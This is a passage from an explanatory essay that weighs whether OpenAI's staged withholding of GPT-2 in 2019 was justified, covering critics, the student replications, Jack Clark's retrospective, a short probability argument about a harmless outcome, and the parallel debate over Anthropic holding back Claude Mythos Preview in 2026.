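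Part of the contrast with GPT-2 arises because OpenAI can now see more of what its users do, so the numbers of known cases aren't directly comparable. The newer models are also much more useful to an operator. GPT-2 could continue a text, while these groups asked ChatGPT to edit reports, write code and process lists of usernames. More documented misuse doesn't necessarily mean more influence, though. OpenAI thought the Russian campaign it exposed in August 2026 had reached only relatively small audiences.

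In *Import AI 375* (2024), Jack Clark revisited OpenAI's original predictions five years later. He wrote that everything OpenAI predicted had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also thought the effects had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. This is one insider's judgment, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the lack of confirmed abuse of GPT-2.

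Clark explained the delay by saying that OpenAI had imagined misuse by people as skilled and well-funded as itself, and few such people existed. Most troublesome uses became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues partly foresaw this in 2019, when they warned that a simple public interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, though they could not predict when.

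OpenAI's list also missed low-grade content produced to make money online, which Clark considered probably the most disruptive use of language models by 2024.

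## What are the arguments that the outcome vindicates or discredits the caution?

Critics of OpenAI note that nobody has documented serious harm from GPT-2 and that two students recreated it. Defenders reply that nine months was a short delay to accept in order to study a new risk, and that the misuses OpenAI listed did eventually happen. The outcome alone does little to settle the dispute, because OpenAI never said that harm was likely. People took up the argument again in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

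### The charge of publicity

Much of the criticism dates from February 2019, before there was any outcome to judge. According to Zeus News, the researchers Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht joked about the decision, while Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on fast.ai, set out the case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have published the model.

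Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration version, which can't have eased suspicions of a publicity stunt. OpenAI wanted coverage, as Clark said openly on launch day. But a laboratory can want attention and still be worried, and its motives are not evidence of how dangerous the model was.

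OpenAI later moved some way towards its critics. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. The passage seems to have been harsher at first, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes it with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized".

### The copies

A more serious criticism is that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Connor Leahy, a student, announced in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the 1.5B model and would publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on cloud services, and Google had given him free computing time. He explained his reasons and asked people to talk him out of publishing.

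Clark and two of GPT-2's developers spent an hour with Leahy without convincing him. Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and on 13 June he wrote, "I have decided to not release my model". He still stood by most of his original arguments, but he now thought that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should by then be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

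Leahy had also discovered that his copy was much worse than he had believed. In *Addendum*, a short note from the same day, he admitted mistakes such as letting training texts mix with test texts. The copy was weaker than even the 124M version, so he called his decision mostly symbolic.

The next attempt to copy GPT-2 succeeded in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774M version, when two master's students at Brown University published a model of the full size. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. The students adapted the code of Grover, which generates and detects fake news articles, and collected web pages linked from Reddit, much as OpenAI had. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again provided the computing. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most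 of the standard test collections.

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, rightly concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2, as the students did. But most of the people OpenAI had seen discussing misuse knew little about machine learning, and a spammer could not have counted on the free computing that the students got from Google. Withholding GPT-2 probably kept a model of its size away from such people until August, when the students' copy became available to download. In practice, the delay lasted about six months rather than the nine months of the staged release.

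Two critics took a middle position in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staged release was "particularly useful in this case" because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had also used a staged release for Grover. He applauded the attempt at a gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

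Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, told the magazine that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text. If so, the delay set back safety work. But OpenAI's RoBERTa detector needed only samples of GPT-2's text, not the model itself, and outside researchers could download such samples from May, so the setback was probably modest.

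### The case for waiting

The Gradient also published an essay on the other side. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, at a time when people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This was its response to people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also makes fakes possible. Its writer thought considering misuse was "the only sustainable path to progress in AI research".

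Defenders can also argue, in hindsight, that the precaution did little harm. Researchers had the smaller versions in the meantime, and MIT Technology Review reported in August that people were already using GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and develop medical question-answering systems. The delay also gave partners such as Cornell and CTEC time to study the larger versions. OpenAI wrote in November that Cornell's results made it "more inclined" to release the 1.5B model, because readers found its stories only slightly more credible than those of the 774M model. CTEC's finding about extremist propaganda was a reason against release, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

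OpenAI also deserves some credit for its list of misuses, but not much. People were already writing spam, phishing messages and fake posts by hand, so it was fairly safe to predict that they would eventually use a text generator.

The remaining argument is that GPT-2 was practice for something more dangerous, so it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Such practice was the point of the "test case" OpenAI wanted to provide. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, OpenAI would have to generate its own evidence. Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had revealed many subtle difficulties.

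Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Lawfare reports that Grover's makers decided against releasing a large version partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs published a 345M version of its own generator on the grounds that models of that size were already public.

In August 2019 OpenAI expected staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, to become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". But according to The Decoder, the industry settled on testing models and adding safeguards before release, rather than publishing them in increasing sizes. Nolan quotes Brundage as saying that the GPT-2 launch nevertheless "foreshadowed OpenAI’s current philosophy of iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems step by step and learns from their use. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models on their own servers and control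 access, so it is hard to say how much of today's practice comes from GPT-2.

### Right about the misuse, wrong about the timing

In his 2024 essay, Clark was more critical of the decision than many of its defenders were. He concluded that people who understand a technology can often foresee how others will use it, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and with how much damage.

One argument was that strong claims need experimental evidence. OpenAI had listed impersonation as a danger without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone. Clark thought the study of fake news articles had been much more helpful because it added facts to the discussion.

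He also suspected that OpenAI had provoked the copying it wanted to delay, and that fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong" if it had published the model at the start. His examples were OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce. The suspicion is plausible for OpenGPT-2, whose subtitle was "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". It is less convincing for Grover, whose makers also followed OpenAI's example of restraint, and Salesforce could have had its own reasons to build a language model.

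The other main lesson Clark drew was that it is impossible to control a technology whose cost falls as quickly as GPT-2's did. To be conservative, he doubled a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train in 2019. He also doubled his own rough estimate of $250 for 2024. On these figures, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, from $100,000 to $500. Simon Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave an even lower figure of about $20, but his earlier post, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, shows that this was for the smallest version.

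The falling cost of copying a model is a strong argument against withholding one permanently, but OpenAI had expected from the start that others would catch up. A 200-fold fall over five years means the cost drops by a factor of about 2.9 a year, or 2.2 in nine months. At that rate, a model that cost $100,000 to copy in February would still have cost around $45,000 in November, so a short delay can work if somebody uses the time well.

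Clark went on to argue against policies such as licences for AI developers, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported the 2019 post's call for governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects. He conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.

Clark and Brundage seem to mostly agree about what happened with GPT-2, but they differ on what to do when the evidence of danger is weak. Clark worries that people will use imagined risks to justify burdensome policies, while Brundage fears that companies will keep releasing models until the danger is beyond doubt.

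### How much does a harmless outcome prove?

Suppose that in February 2019 a cautious person thought there was a 10% chance that GPT-2 would cause serious harm, and a sceptic thought there was none. The cautious person therefore saw a 90% chance of no serious harm, and the sceptic saw a 100% chance. If no serious harm follows, the evidence favours the sceptic by only 10 to 9. An observer who had trusted both equally should now think there is a 53% chance that the sceptic was right. If the cautious person had put the risk at 90%, the evidence would favour the sceptic by 10 to 1, and the observer should think there is a 91% chance that the sceptic was right.

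The real evidence is weaker, because some harm could have gone unnoticed. The last column of this table assumes a 50% chance that nobody would have noticed serious harm:

| Cautious person's estimate of the risk | Odds for the sceptic if people always notice harm | Odds for the sceptic if they notice it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 to 9 | 20 to 19 |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 20 to 11 |

OpenAI did not publish a probability, but its wording in 2019 was much closer to 10% than to 90%. It wrote that it could "imagine" malicious uses and was not sure that withholding the model was right. In 2024, however, Clark described the company's claims as "very confident" and said it had seen the misuses as "imminent and significant". The outcome therefore counts against what Clark says he and his colleagues believed, but much less against the case they made in public.

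A 10% risk of harm can also justify a delay. If waiting would have prevented half of the harm, it was worth doing as long as the harm would have been more than 20 times as bad as the delay. The copying is therefore a better argument against OpenAI than the harmless outcome, because it suggests that waiting could not have prevented much.

Brundage conceded on X in 2025 that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but said it would not have been responsible given the information OpenAI had. Mowshowitz agrees that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He adds that gradual deployment lets a company test its theory while it can still switch the model off. That argument fits GPT-2 poorly, because OpenAI could cancel the next release but could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

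The delay itself may also have prevented harm, and there is a little evidence that it did. Online discussion of misuse peaked in the spring of 2019, during the press coverage, so an immediate release would have given people the full model when they were most interested in abusing it. By November many had apparently lost interest.

The evidence against the caution is stronger. Anyone could download the full model from November, and OpenAI's monitoring over the following months found no successful misuse. Weiss also showed that the smallest version was good enough to flood a public consultation. If people weren't doing harm with the models they had, a larger one probably wouldn't have made much difference.

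### The same argument about Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark and several other former OpenAI employees had founded, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. About two months later Anthropic released Fable, which Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes as a version of Mythos with safety guardrails.

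Anthropic offered much better evidence for its caution than OpenAI did in February 2019. OpenAI had a list of imagined misuses, some sample texts and a model that wrote product reviews. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

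These figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in impressive results. But a program's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real, whereas nobody could check in February 2019 whether propagandists would want GPT-2. Anthropic's delay also had a clearer purpose than OpenAI's, because it gave software companies time to repair specific flaws, while OpenAI was partly hoping that the public would get used to mistrusting text.

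In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, points out that Clark and the Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement. He accuses them of using the same strategy for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." Stratechery also expresses some sympathy for people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing.

Marcus is right that such warnings attract attention and investors. He also points out that two months later the world had not ended and the model was on sale. That argument has the same weakness as the one from GPT-2's harmless outcome, and Anthropic had said in April that it intended to make models of this class widely available once it had developed safeguards.

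Others thought the caution was justified this time. Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic's "public-spirited process" of briefing the government and working with companies on repairs.

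The objection about copying still applies, though. Willison wanted OpenAI to join the effort because its GPT-5.4 model already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws. If a competitor's model can find the same flaws, defenders have only until that model is released to fix them, however long Anthropic waits to release its own.
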